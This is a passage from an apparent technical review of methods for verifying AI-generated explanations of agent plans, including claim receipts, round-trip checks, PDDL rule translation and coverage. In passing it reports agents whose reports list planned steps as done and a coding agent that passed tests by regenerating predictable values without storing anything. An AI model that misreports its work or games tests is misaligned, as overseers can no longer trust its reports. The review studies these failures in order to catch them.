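In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) address this by issuing a receipt for each claim. The receipt contains the claim's exact position in the answer, the quoted source passage, the version of the source, and a cryptographic fingerprint of the log up to that answer. Another fingerprint ties these parts together, so the fingerprints no longer match if anyone replaces one part with its counterpart from another run. The receipts exposed 1,275 of 1,280 such substitutions. When the experimenters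 moved claims between receipts, the full receipts exposed 99% of the swaps, compared with 18% for ordinary citations with a separate log. The method assumes that the software writing the log is trustworthy.

A valid receipt does not show that the passage supports the claim. Hu and colleagues test that separately, and their simplest rule accepts a claim if at least half of its words appear in the passage. All 16 claims they designed to exploit this rule passed. The rule would also accept "*signed* was false before *send*" based on an entry that reads "*signed* was true before *send*", since four of the five words match.

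On 384 claim-passage pairs labelled by people, the word-matching rule accepted 32% of the unsupported claims, while a stricter rule that also checks for contradictions accepted 7%. On types of wording not used in tuning, the stricter rule accepted 9% and a language model used as a judge accepted 12.5%. But the stricter rule also confirmed 45% of the claims that an answer needed, compared with 58% for word matching.

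A validator's record allows a simpler check. The system can require the language model to write each claim in a fixed form next to the sentence, such as "*signed*, true, before step 4", and a program can compare that form exactly with the entry in the record. The sentence could still differ in meaning from the fixed form, so this reduces the risk of adding unverified facts but doesn't eliminate it.

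### Turning the text back into a record

Rodriguez and colleagues check the whole text by translating it back. One neural network turns a certificate *C* into an explanation. A second network, which receives only the explanation, tries to rebuild the certificate and produces *C′*. An ordinary program then splits both certificates into facts, such as "third state on the path: CollateralCheck", and compares them. If *F(C)* is the set of facts in *C*, the two measures are

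`soundness = |F(C) ∩ F(C′)| / |F(C′)|`

`completeness = |F(C) ∩ F(C′)| / |F(C)|`

Soundness is the share of facts stated in the explanation that are in the record, and completeness is the share of facts in the record that the explanation includes. Both scores are accurate only if the second network reads the explanation correctly.

An explanation of the valid contract plan might read: "The agent had the contract when it signed it. When it sent the contract, the document had a date and a signature, and the client's address was on file. The client had recently confirmed that address."

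| Claim | Matching check |
|---|---|
| The agent had the contract when it signed it | *have* before *sign* |
| The contract had a date when the agent sent it | *dated* before *send* |
| It had a signature | *signed* before *send* |
| The address was on file | *address* before *send* |
| The client had recently confirmed the address | none |

If the rebuilt record contains all five claims, soundness is 4/5, or 0.80, and completeness is 4/7, or about 0.57. The explanation leaves out *have* before *date*, *have* before *send*, and the goal test.

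The low completeness does little harm here, because readers don't need to be told three times that the agent had the contract. How much an explanation can leave out depends on the argument it reports. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that a description of a path can skip some states, but that omitting one state from an inductive invariant (a set of states that the system never leaves) may break the proof. They are stricter about soundness and treat an explanation as unsound if it contains a single wrong fact, so this one would fail despite its score of 0.80.

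By that standard, 90.0% of the explanations of 420 test certificates were sound. For comparison, the team tested all 16 combinations of four language models, with one model writing the explanation and one rebuilding the certificate. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.5 in both roles, reached 76.1%.

The comparison favors the trained system less clearly than it seems to. That system had 37 different settings for generating text, and for some types of certificate it ran them all and used the round-trip comparison to choose the best result. Its best single setting reached only 61.7%, worse than the language models did without such selection. The comparison program also requires names to match exactly. When Claude wrote "CounterPartyExposure" for "CounterpartyExposure", the program counted an invented state, though hardly any reader would be misled. The results are better evidence for generating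 many candidates and checking them than for choosing small trained networks over language models.

The tests also come from a single domain, financial compliance, with 207 named states, and none involve plans. Soundness fell to 82.4% on sentence patterns left out of training. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest extending the method to planning, where the rebuilt plan would have to contain the same actions and causal structure, but they have not tried it. Confidentiality rules prevent them from releasing the full code and data.

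### What the reconstruction can miss

Even when given the reference explanations, the second network rebuilt only 96.4% of the certificates without a wrong fact, so the check rejects about 3.6% of good explanations. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore call 90.0% a lower bound on the true figure. That follows only if the check never passes a bad explanation, and they give no rate for that error.

Two tests checked whether the second network really reads the text. Shuffling the words cut the pass rate of the best single setting from 61.7% to 6.2%, and swapping two state names cut it to 17.1%. Some of the swaps that passed were probably harmless, because order doesn't matter in certificates that list a set. However, both tests only rearrange the text and never add a claim to it.

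An added claim could go undetected because the second network can output only the names of states and a few special symbols. It has no way to express "the client had recently confirmed that address". If it skips that sentence, the rebuilt record contains four facts, all correct, and soundness rises from 0.80 to 4/4 = 1.00. The phrase about exploring nearby states could pass for the same reason. The team's generator has a vocabulary of only 543 words and symbols, which limits what it can make up. This gap would matter much more if a language model wrote the text, because it has no such limit.

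One remedy would be to delete each sentence in turn and rebuild the record from the rest. If the record stays the same, the sentence either repeats another one or contains only claims that the check can't detect. The system could then remove the sentence or pass it to a person. This method would still miss a false clause inside an otherwise useful sentence.

### Checking one claim at a time

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, check claims individually instead of rebuilding a whole record. Their system, Sauron, grades the work of AI agents against a list of criteria, but its method would also suit explanations. A language model investigates the log and the final state of the environment and submits claims, each with a type of evidence and the location of its source. Software retrieves the source and then does one of three things:

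- It compares an exact claim, such as "the stored savings goal is $20,000", with the stored value.
- It sends a claim that needs interpretation to a separate model call, which receives only the claim and the cited passage.
- It rejects the claim if it can't retrieve the source.

A criterion counts as met only if verified claims support it, and the system keeps a receipt that lists those claims. For the contract, a claim about the recipient's address could point to the "to" field of the logged *send* call, and a program could compare the two addresses without a model.

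On 2,586 criteria that people had labelled, Sauron had an F1 score of 0.96, and the best rival had 0.92. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed failures and false alarms. In a separate test with planted faults, Sauron caught 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of clean runs. The same rival, given the full log, caught 74% and raised false alarms on 7%.

Much of this advantage comes from simply reading the log. Without the log, Sauron's F1 fell by 0.15 on a smaller test set, whereas turning off the verification of claims lowered it by only 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%. Turning off just the mechanical comparison of exact claims made no difference, because the set contained few such claims and the model handled them well. A validator's record consists almost entirely of exact claims, so mechanical comparison could check most of them.

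The reliability of an interpretive check depends on the model that makes it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to judge claims in coding agents' reports that simple rules couldn't match to the log. They then judged 99 of these claims by hand and found 63 unsupported. The model had accepted 37 of the 63. They rightly drew no conclusions from its verdicts, but a deployed system that relied on them would have shown those 37 claims to users as verified.

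### Showing that something did not happen

Explanations often contain negative claims, such as "no later step removed the signature" or "nobody else received the contract". Unlike positive claims, which a single entry in a validator's record can support, negative claims require a complete record. A validator's record meets this requirement because it lists every fact that is true after each step, and any unlisted fact is false under the model. But a validator that stops at the first failed action can't support the claim that a plan has only one fault.

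Event logs do not provide that assurance. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, work through an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approved every external email its agent sent in March. The firm's policy covers emails with attachments. The agent keeps a log, a separate server records approvals, and the mail gateway records deliveries.

| What the logs contain | Verdict |
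|---|---|
| The agent sent an email, and a complete approval log has no approval for it | Contradicted |
| The approval log for that hour is lost | Undecidable |
| The agent's signed log lists three emails and the gateway lists four, from an account that people also use | Undecidable for the fourth email |

If two possible histories would leave identical records, and a claim is true in one and false in the other, anyone who reads only those records has to give the same answer for both. Answering "true" or "false" would be wrong in one of the histories, so the only safe answer is "undecidable", meaning that the records do not settle the claim.

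An agent that writes its own log can create this situation by leaving out an email. Signing the log doesn't help, because a signature protects existing entries but can't reveal a missing one. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which a tamper-evident log that the agent's software kept about itself exposed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28.

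To show that an event did not happen, a system needs a source that would have recorded it and evidence that the source is complete for the period. In *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026), the checker has to cover every page of the supplied record, report a negative result for each, and find an event that marks the deadline. If the search is unfinished, the matter remains unknown. *Correct Answers from Insufficient Histories* (2026) instead uses logs in strict time order, where either a marker at the end or any complete entry after the cutoff shows that nothing earlier is missing. If the office's mail log has these properties and contains an entry from Wednesday, it can support "the contract had not gone out by Tuesday".

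*Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) adds a useful test of the rules for reaching verdicts. Deleting records may change a verdict to "unknown", but must never change "supported" to "ruled out" or the reverse. A system that reports "the agent never asked for approval" after someone deletes the approval log fails this test.

### When the system has to abstain

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, apply the argument about identical records to all kinds of claims. They call a set of evidence sufficient for a claim if the claim has the same truth value in any two runs that leave that evidence. Suppose the contract agent's log contains "*send*: success" but not the recipient. A run that used the client's current address and one that used an old address would leave the same log. The log would be sufficient for "the mail service accepted the message" but not for "the contract went to the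 current address", and no later analysis of the log could determine which address was used.

The verifier also checks whether the records include every expected run. The researchers sign a list of these runs before the experiment starts. The verifier then recomputes each claim from the evidence and returns Pass, Invalid or Inconclusive. If evidence is missing, it must not use the reported number instead.

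Zhu and Chang tried this on 1,392 records from experiments in which buyer and seller agents negotiated over hotel offers. The verifier's results matched all five verdicts from an earlier manual audit and were as expected for all 11 planted faults, with no false alarms on eight harmless changes. These tests were small and designed by the same team, and Zhu and Chang acknowledge that even a crude rule could match five verdicts. They then committed to a list of 30 new transactions. Coverage passed with all 30 receipts, but the verifier returned Inconclusive when only 29 were valid. When they withheld the private data instead, coverage still passed, but the claims about profit and welfare became inconclusive.

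The verifier checks coverage only against the list, so it cannot detect a transaction that never reached the recording system. The rules were also hard to follow. When a language model was asked to predict the verifier's verdicts from the specification, it matched only 3 of 11. Zhu and Chang treat this result as exploratory because they had to change the procedure after a first attempt failed.

Sauron handles missing evidence differently, marking a criterion as unmet if its budget runs out. That default is sensible for grading, since an agent shouldn't get credit for work that nobody can confirm, but in an explanation it could produce a false statement. A user would respond differently to "the agent did not check the address" than to "the log doesn't show whether the agent checked the address", so an explanation needs a third answer besides met and unmet.

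### True sentences that mislead

"All checks passed" is true of the valid contract plan, but it would also be true if the verifier had run one check, or none. Soundness and completeness scores can't reveal missing checks, because both compare the explanation with the record. If the record has one entry and the explanation states it, both scores are 1.00.

The system can at least report how many checks passed. To make that number meaningful, it could record the expected checks before the verifier runs, as Zhu and Chang's signed list suggests, then report "seven of seven planned checks passed" and let the user open the list. If a crash skipped the check on *signed*, the report would show six of seven. The count still wouldn't cover requirements that nobody formalised.

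Agents' reports about their own work can leave out most of what they did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared such reports with the logs of real coding sessions from a collection of 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. A model that read only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log, and the reports were no fuller in sessions that later needed human correction.

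Leaving out ten actions in eleven may be reasonable, since a developer doesn't want to read about every file the agent opened, but the reader could mistake the report for a full account. In the same study, reports resembled the agent's stated plan more closely as its work departed from that plan. A contract agent that skipped a planned address lookup might still list it as done, so an explanation of what happened should draw on the log of executed actions rather than the plan.

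*Record Sufficiency* (2026) describes records for changes in public registries that list both the claims they support and the claims they don't. A similar record for the contract might list "the address is current" and "the client has read the contract" as unsupported. A template could print the relevant item beside the result, which would help most when the user's question makes the result easy to misread. For example, if a user asks whether the contract is legally binding, "*signed* was true before *send*" is accurate, but the user could easily take it to mean yes.

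Linking words can mislead too. "The agent dated the contract first because sending requires a date" joins two true statements but gives the wrong reason for the order, since sending also requires a signature. The agent has to date the contract before signing it because dating would erase an earlier signature. A checker that looks up the two facts separately would pass the sentence. To catch the error, the system has to treat "because" as a separate claim and look for the causal link or delete effect that would support it.

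## Where the checked rules come from and how they go wrong

An explanation can match its verification record exactly and still be false, because the verifier tests the plan against rules that may be wrong. Experts used to write these rules by hand, but language models increasingly write them from the user's request and any available documentation.

### From requests and documents to formal rules

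The user's request usually supplies the starting facts and the goal of a PDDL task, while manuals, tool descriptions and office policies supply the actions.

In *An LLM-powered Collaborative Task Planning Framework* (Favier, La and colleagues, 2025), a language model splits a vague constraint into smaller, explicit ones and explains its choices, which the user can correct. The model then writes each constraint in PDDL3, a version of PDDL that can express rules about the whole course of a plan, such as "never unlock the green door". The translation can use only facts that the domain model contains. If the domain model has no fact for "the manager approved it", nobody can encode a rule about approval, and the constraint may disappear. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which translates English into a logic of events over time, reports that such gaps in vocabulary were the main obstacle to formalizing driving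 laws.

Action rules need a similar translation. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) takes the preconditions of software functions from their documentation, and warns that nobody has formally proved all of its translations correct. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) turns an agent's instructions, tool definitions and policy documents into Cedar, a language for access rules. A hard critic, which rejects bad syntax and contradictory rules, determines when the loop stops, but the rules it accepts can still differ from the documents.

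Documents also tend to put exceptions far from the rules they modify. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes an Amazon service called ARc that translates company policies into logic. One airline's policy started by denying refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated. Much later, it listed exceptions, including passengers whom the airline had refused to board. ARc turned both passages into unconditional rules that contradicted each other, so when someone described such a passenger, it reported that the situation was impossible, which exposed the mistake. If ARc had missed the exception altogether, it would have rejected a valid refund without reporting a contradiction.

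The contract task can go wrong in similar ways:

| Error | Example | Result | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | *send* doesn't require *signed* | An unsigned contract passes | "Everything that sending requires was true." |
| Wrong effect | *date* doesn't delete *signed* | Signing before dating passes | "The contract had a valid signature when it went out." |
| Extra precondition | *sign* requires an undated contract | No plan passes | "Sending this contract is impossible." |
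| Dropped constraint | The user said "after the manager approves it", but no rule mentions approval | An unapproved contract passes | "The plan meets all your conditions." |
| Misread request | The user wanted the contract ready to send, but the goal is *sent* | The agent sends it | "*Send* is there because you asked for the contract to go out." |

If the rules are too strict, the user gets no plan, which may prompt someone to investigate. Mistakes are easier to miss when the rules are too loose, because the user still gets a plan that passed the check and an explanation of it.

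### What one missing precondition does

Suppose an office handbook says that outgoing contracts need a date and an address, and doesn't mention signatures because everyone there knows about them. A language model writes the rules from the handbook and leaves *signed* out of the preconditions of *send*. The plan that the validator rejected earlier now passes:

| Step | Tests | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
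| Start | | address |
| 1. fetch | none | address, have |
| 2. sign | have: true | address, have, signed |
| 3. date | have: true | address, have, dated |
| 4. send | have: true; dated: true; address: true | address, have, dated, sent |
| Goal | sent: true | |

All six tests pass. If the user asks whether the contract was ready to go out, the system can answer, "Yes. Sending requires the contract, a date and an address, and all three were in place." The methods for checking an explanation's wording would accept this answer because each part matches the rules and the record, but the client would still receive a contract without a valid signature.

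The system would give an even worse answer to "why does the plan include *sign*?" It would report that signing serves no purpose, because no causal link leads from *sign* to a later step. A planning program looking for the shortest plan would leave *sign* out. The language model's narration might be more accurate, since the model has probably learned that contracts need signatures. A disagreement between the narration and the record can therefore be a reason to check the rules.

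### Testing the rules with EgRAT

EgRAT, the system that Vasileiou and colleagues use to repair domain models, tests a set of rules on small tasks with known answers. A language model receives a description of the domain and a list of names for its facts and actions, and writes the preconditions and effects. A solver then tries 20 tasks under those rules, ten of them solvable and ten impossible. The rules forbid too much if the solver fails on a solvable task, and allow too much if it solves an impossible one.

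After a failure, EgRAT tells the language model which rules were responsible. In one example, the robot arm has to put block A on block B, but the rules wrongly require A to be on the table when the arm stacks it. Picking A up takes it off the table, so the solver finds no plan. EgRAT computes a minimal unsatisfiable subset of the rules and reports two that conflict:

- Picking up a block means that it is no longer on the table.
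- Stacking a block requires it to be on the table.

It adds that at least one of them is wrong and asks for a revision.

For an impossible task, EgRAT shows the model the plan that should not have worked and the smallest set of rules that made it work. For example, the rules might let the arm lift a block only when it is *not* clear, the opposite of the real requirement. The explanation would then include that precondition and the effect that puts the block in the arm. These are verifier-grounded explanations too, but their reader is a language model. Each round addresses one failed task, and EgRAT keeps the best-scoring rules from up to ten rounds.

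Vasileiou and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2 on six domains. They damaged each domain's description by removing, adding or reversing 40%, 60% or 80% of its preconditions and effects, which gave 18 settings. They ran each setting five times and averaged the scores. EgRAT reached rules that passed all 20 tasks in 15 settings. A version that told GPT-5.2 which task had failed, but not which rules were responsible, did so in three.

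Without the explanations, GPT-5.2 tended to make the rules too strict. In 12 settings, its best rules passed none of the solvable tasks but nine or ten of the impossible ones. A total score of 10 out of 20 can be worthless, because rules that never allow any action would also pass all ten impossible tasks.

All three of EgRAT's failures were in Mystery Blocksworld, with its disguised names:

| Share of the description damaged | Solvable tasks passed | Impossible tasks passed |
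|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 60% | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 80% | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

At the two lower levels of damage, the rules allowed every valid plan but also several invalid ones, so a verifier that used them would pass bad plans. EgRAT repaired the ordinary Blocksworld rules at every level of damage, but Vasileiou and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.2 relied partly on what it already knew about blocks. Such knowledge may not help with an organisation's own rules, since a model is unlikely to have learned in training that, in a particular office, dating a contract voids the signature.

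In this experiment, "correct" rules are rules that pass 20 tests, but faulty rules can pass such tests too, as the contract example shows. If *send* doesn't require *signed*, the agent can reach a state in which the contract is sent but unsigned. It can also reach that state under the correct rules, by signing the contract, sending it and then dating it again. The faulty rules therefore make exactly the same goals reachable as the correct ones, so no number of tests that check only whether a goal is reachable can tell them apart.

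A limit on the number of steps would reveal the error, because the faulty rules allow a three-step plan and the correct ones require four. EgRAT's solver works with such a limit, so its test suite could include this case. A more direct test would check that the validator rejects the plan fetch, sign, date, send. But someone has to think of these tests, and anyone who does probably already knows the missing rule. Vasileiou and colleagues acknowledge that their tests require some prior knowledge of the domain.

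### How often language models translate correctly

Published scores for translation range from almost zero to almost 100%, partly because they measure different things. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) gave language models the domain file and a problem description, and asked them to write only the problem file. A program could read 96.1% of GPT-4o's files, and 94.4% described a problem with a solution, but only 24.8% described the right problem. A planning program could therefore have found a valid plan for the wrong problem in roughly seven cases out of ten.

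The test for the right problem is strict. It fills in the facts that a goal leaves unstated, represents each file as a network of objects and facts, and checks whether the networks match. The errors it caught varied in seriousness. The models often added object types that the domain didn't use, and scores rose considerably when the test ignored these types.

Huang and Zhang (2024), in *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, asked models to write the action rules as well. They counted a translation as correct if it led to a plan that worked under the true rules. They also varied the wording of the descriptions, from sentences that listed every precondition and effect to the way a person might naturally explain the task. The table gives the number of correct results out of 100:

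| Domain and model | Every rule listed | Partly natural | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, GPT-4o | 89 | 67 | 60 |
| Blocksworld, o3-mini | 94 | 70 | 68 |
| Logistics, GPT-4o | 13 | 13 | 2 |
| Logistics, o3-mini | 47 | 39 | 7 |

On Barman, a cocktail-making domain with 12 actions, neither model got any problems right, even when the description listed every rule. Natural descriptions are harder partly because they leave out what people can infer, such as that the top block of a stack has nothing on it. Of 20 sampled GPT-4o failures on naturally worded Logistics problems, 17 had a wrong precondition and 9 had a wrong effect.

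On the same Logistics problems, o3-mini produced the most worrying result for explanations. A planning program found plans for 43 of the model's 100 translations, but only 7 of those plans worked under the true rules. A validator using o3-mini's rules would have passed the other 36 as well, and a system could have explained every step in them.

A checker's verdicts can be more accurate than the translations behind them, because a wrong translation can still produce the right verdict. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, a workshop paper from November 2025, GPT-5 translated plans and their goals for a model checker. The checker's verdicts of "valid" and "invalid" had an F1 score of 96.3% against the known answers, excluding the 6.9% of cases that ended as unknown. The paper reports that some translations passed without fully reflecting the plan's intent. When GPT-5 judged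 the plans directly, its F1 score was 99.65%. On these problems, translation therefore made the verdicts slightly less accurate, but it produced a formal model that other people could inspect.

*Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models*, a 2026 workshop paper by Saraiva and Kirste, reports the best results for exact translation. The language models built each problem through calls to planning software, which rejected any addition that didn't fit the domain. Across 2,550 problems, Qwen 3.5 made 6 wrong translations and GPT-OSS made 15. Accuracy was between 98% and 100% in every domain.

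These conditions were favourable, since the action rules were already available and the descriptions followed templates. When the same models wrote each problem file as a single text, they still got 93% to 94% right. The tools therefore explain only part of the improvement over GPT-4o's 24.8%, and newer models and easier wording probably explain much of the rest. Saraiva and Kirste also found that seven of the 21 wrong translations led to valid plans, so a valid plan doesn't prove that the translation was right.

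An and colleagues report 99.4% "soundness" for ARc, but they use the word differently from its meaning in "sound verifier". They define it as 1 minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals, so a system that never approved anything would score 100%. In 1,689 decisions about answers to policy questions, ARc approved 179 answers, 10 of them wrongly. It approved only 14.9% of the answers it should have approved.

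This measure suits a company that wants few wrong approvals overall and can send rejected answers to a person. It is less useful to someone reading an approved answer, who would want to know that about one approval in 18 was wrong. An and colleagues also translated both the policies and the answers automatically, whereas the models Balyo and colleagues tested only had to translate goals.

Some measured errors may also come from the benchmarks. *NeuroSTAR* removed 48.43% of the examples in its test sets because they were ambiguous or inconsistent. When a sentence has two reasonable meanings, a translation that differs from the reference may still be sensible, but it could have the meaning the user didn't intend.

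### Translating the same text several times

A single translation doesn't show whether the text has another reading. ARc therefore has three language models translate each answer and uses a solver to compare the results. Requiring all three to agree reduced the number of wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also reduced the share of correct answers that ARc approved from 28.0% to 14.9%.

Several models can misread a sentence in the same way, so agreement among them does not prove that a translation is right. In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) tested majority voting on security requirements for Amazon's cloud services. Experts judged 20 of the results and found that voting had chosen an unsafe translation in 25% of cases.

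Acar and Goldweber instead arrange the translations from strictest to loosest. For example, "all requests to the payment service must be authenticated" could mean that both computers need certificates plus a token for payments, that they need only certificates, or that each request needs any valid credential. Their system starts with a strict version that a language model judges to be sufficient. It then uses the language model to check whether the extra cases allowed by the next, looser version would still satisfy the requirement. If the model wrongly rejects those cases, the rule stays stricter than necessary, but a violation can get through only if the model wrongly accepts them.

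The system made no unsafe choices in the 20 cases. When the researchers removed the ordering and asked the same language model about each translation separately, the model made unsafe choices in 25% of cases and rejected every translation in another 30%. Twenty cases is a small sample, though. In a larger set of 152 requirements, Acar and Goldweber confirmed three unsafe choices and noted there may be more.

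For the contract, *signed* might mean that the sender has signed or that both parties have. A verifier that requires both signatures is safer, though it may block a contract that was ready. To choose between the two meanings, the system could also ask the user, "Can the agent send a contract that only you have signed?"

### Translating the rules back into English

Favier and colleagues have a second language model translate the formal constraints back into English, so the user can check them without reading PDDL. They use a different model to reduce the chance that it repeats the first one's bias. Their demonstration doesn't measure how often users notice an error.

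A program can make a similar comparison without the user. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a statement into logic, back into English and into logic again. A formal tool then tests whether the two logical versions are equivalent. If they differ, the system tries to find and repair the faulty step.

Agreement after a round trip from logic to English and back is some evidence that the translation is right, but an ambiguity can survive the trip. *Signed* can become "signed" in English and *signed* again in logic without anyone settling who has to sign. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) cautions that such agreement is not always a reliable sign of a correct translation. It compares the original and the translation clause by clause in both directions. This should help catch a dropped condition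 such as "after the manager approves it", because that clause would have no match, but it can't recover a condition that the user never wrote down.

### Asking a person to approve the rules

Human approval helps only if people notice errors in the rules. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, some with experience in formal methods, whether sets of formal rules would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a game of capture the flag. On average, participants were right 45% of the time. They tended to approve the rules, which made them more accurate on valid sets and less accurate on invalid ones. Simply showing users the formal rules and asking for approval is therefore a poor safeguard.

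People may do better with more help. ARc can show its rules in English sentences built from templates, flag contradictions and run test questions. In a case study on Ryanair's refund policy, An and colleagues compared the automatic translation with a version that a person had revised over several hours. Wrong approvals fell from 2 out of 13 to 0 out of 20, and the share of correct answers that ARc approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. The result is encouraging, but the study covered one policy and 62 test cases, and only about a third of the cases were kept out of the revision process.

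The reviewer also had to deal with questions the policy left open. For example, the policy offered a refund after a delay of at least five hours but didn't make clear whether this applied to passengers who still took the flight. Another language model could choose an answer, but only the airline could say which one it meant. Asking a language model to review its own translation seems to help even less. In Saraiva and Kirste's experiments, self-review turned a wrong translation into a right one in only 2.7% of runs.

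People may find it easier to answer questions about specific cases than to approve a list of rules. ARc can use a solver to generate such cases from the rules, and the same would work for the contract. A user who reads "sending requires the contract, a date and an address" might approve it without noticing that it leaves out the signature. The system could instead ask, "These rules allow the agent to send an unsigned contract. Is that right?"

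## What an explanation may truthfully claim when checking is partial

Suppose the office spots the missing precondition, corrects the rules and approves them. The validator then passes the plan (fetch, date, sign, send), and all seven checks succeed. The user still can't conclude that the client will get the contract, because the validator tests the plan only against the domain model.

### What a pass establishes

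Let *I* be the starting state, *M* the domain model, *G* the goal and *π* the plan. Write `result(π, I, M)` for the state that the plan's actions produce under the update rule. If any precondition fails, there is no result. A pass means:

`result(π, I, M) exists and contains every fact in G`

In words, this plan reaches goal *G* from state *I* under model *M*. That is weaker than "this plan will do what you want", which also requires that:

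- the facts in *I* are true when the agent starts;
- each action has the effects listed in *M*, needs nothing that *M* leaves out, and does nothing else that matters;
- the agent carries out this plan and nobody interferes;
- the user would accept any outcome in which *G* holds.

A plan validator tests none of these conditions.

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in software in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*. They call the difference between the model and the real world the model gap, and the difference between the written requirements and what people want the requirement gap. In their example, someone asked a coding agent to speed up a program that stores values. The agent made it six times faster, and it passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored anything. The test values were predictable, so the program regenerated them on request. The tests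 did not represent real use, and the requirements did not state that the program must keep whatever values it receives.

Krentsel and colleagues also define an evaluation gap, which arises when the evaluator accepts something that breaks the written requirements even within the model. A sound proof closes this gap. They argue that, in general, nobody can certify that the other two gaps are closed when the world keeps changing.

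### Three coverage figures

Suppose the user had written, "Send the contract to my client's lawyer before Friday, and don't copy anyone else." This request has four requirements: the contract is sent, it goes to the client's lawyer, it goes before Friday, and nobody else gets a copy. The goal *sent* covers only the first. The fact *address* means only that some address is on file, which may not be the lawyer's.

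A system might explain the plan like this: "This plan sends a dated, signed contract to the right person before Friday." The verification record supports the claims that the plan sends the contract, that the contract has a date and that it has a signature. It doesn't support the claims about the person or the deadline. Coverage can therefore mean three different things:

| Figure | What it is a share of | Contract example |
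|---|---|---|
| Precondition coverage | The plan's listed preconditions that the verifier tested | 6 of 6 |
| Requirement coverage | The user's requirements that the specification expresses | 1 of 4 |
| Claim coverage | The explanation's claims that have support in the record | 3 of 5 |

A system can raise claim coverage to 100% by deleting "to the right person before Friday" from its explanation. The shorter explanation is true, but requirement coverage is still one in four, and the user has lost the only sign that the person and the deadline mattered. Averaging the three figures would hide this, so a system should report them separately.

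Even 100% precondition coverage can be misleading, because it counts only the preconditions listed in the domain model. If the domain model omitted *signed* from the preconditions of *send*, coverage would be five of five.

Requirement coverage is harder to count. This user stated four wishes but presumably also wants the attachment to open. Krentsel and colleagues point out that people often find it easier to judge a particular result than to state a general rule, and change their minds when they see what a system does. For example, a manager may realise that refunds need human approval only after an agent pays out a four-figure sum. Reporting "25% of your requirements checked" would therefore imply a known total that doesn't exist. It would be better to list the four wishes and mark three of them as unchecked.

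### What a full set of passes can miss

The starting facts may be out of date. If the lawyer moved to another firm last month, the validator will still pass the plan. The rules can also become outdated. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a program that runs correctly until a driver update reduces the memory available to it. They recommend that developers state important assumptions, monitor them and record their versions. For the contract, the explanation could give the version of the office rules and the time of the address lookup.

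The list of preconditions may also be incomplete. *Send* has four, but sending a real email also requires a working account, a network connection and an attachment below the size limit. Someone could add these and then think of others. It is difficult to state every condition that an intended outcome depends on. AI researchers call this the qualification problem, a name that goes back to John McCarthy.

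*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) illustrates the difficulty with a contract for building refrigerators that specifies a temperature of 3 to 6 degrees, a power limit, a price and a volume. A refrigerator could meet all of these and still weigh more than a ton or fling projectiles when someone opens the door. The specification can also be too strict, because a good refrigerator will miss the temperature range if its owner puts a working toaster inside. People fill such gaps with common sense, but a validator can't. An explanation can therefore state that "all the listed preconditions held", but not that "everything needed to send the contract was in place". The earlier 94% bound on a plan's chance of being feasible has the same limit.

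Actions can have effects that the model does not include. If the office's mail system automatically saves outgoing attachments to a shared folder, other people can read the contract, but the validator's final state will not include this fact. The record is complete only for the facts in the model.

Finally, some requirements have no formal test, such as a user may have that the covering email be tactful and honest. *Containment Verification* (2026), which proves limits on the actions an AI system can take, excludes truthfulness and non-manipulation because testing them requires someone to interpret what the system wrote. The planning system can offer only a soft critic's opinion of the email.

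### Rules that pass because they never apply

Many rules have the form "for every *x*, if *P(x)* then *Q(x)*". Such a rule is true whenever nothing satisfies *P*, which logicians call vacuous truth. For example, the rule "the agent encrypts every copy it sends to a third party" holds if the agent sends no copies. Telling the user that the agent complied with the rule would be misleading in that case, since it suggests that the agent encrypted something.

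A naming mistake can make a rule vacuous in every run. Suppose a rule requires approval before every call to *email_contract*, but the tool's name is *send*. Every plan will then satisfy the rule, including plans that send the contract without approval.

Adding a requirement to the specification can also create a vacuous test. Suppose a developer tries to cover the user's fourth wish by adding the fact *copied* and requiring it to be false at the end. The fact is false at the start and no action adds it, so every plan passes. Requirement coverage rises from one in four to two in four, but the test provides no evidence about copies. It becomes informative only if someone also models how *send* could create a copy.

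*Containment Verification* describes a similar failure, in which the proof succeeds and all the paper's other checks pass, but nothing monitors the system's actions at run time. The paper calls for an additional check that each safety result applies to at least one reachable situation. A simpler safeguard for explanations is to record how many times each rule applied, as in "The encryption rule applied to no emails," which is accurate and hard to misread.

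### A proof before the run and a monitor during it

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines several safeguards in one planner for agents that use tools. A language model drafts formal rules from policy documents and tool descriptions. People correct the draft, then check that at least one rule covers each policy clause about an action that changes something, provided that a log of tool calls contains enough information to test the clause. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 98 rules in total.

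One airline rule lets the agent cancel a reservation only after confirming that the passenger hasn't already flown part of it:

`for every Cancel(r), there is an earlier No-Flown(r) that returned true`

The system then works as follows:

1. A language model writes a plan with branches for different situations. Dafny, an automated program verifier, tries to prove that every call meets its preconditions, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path obeys the rules.
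2. If a proof fails, the model receives the error and revises the plan, up to eight times. If some rules remain unproved, the system uses the best partly verified plan and warns the agent about those rules.
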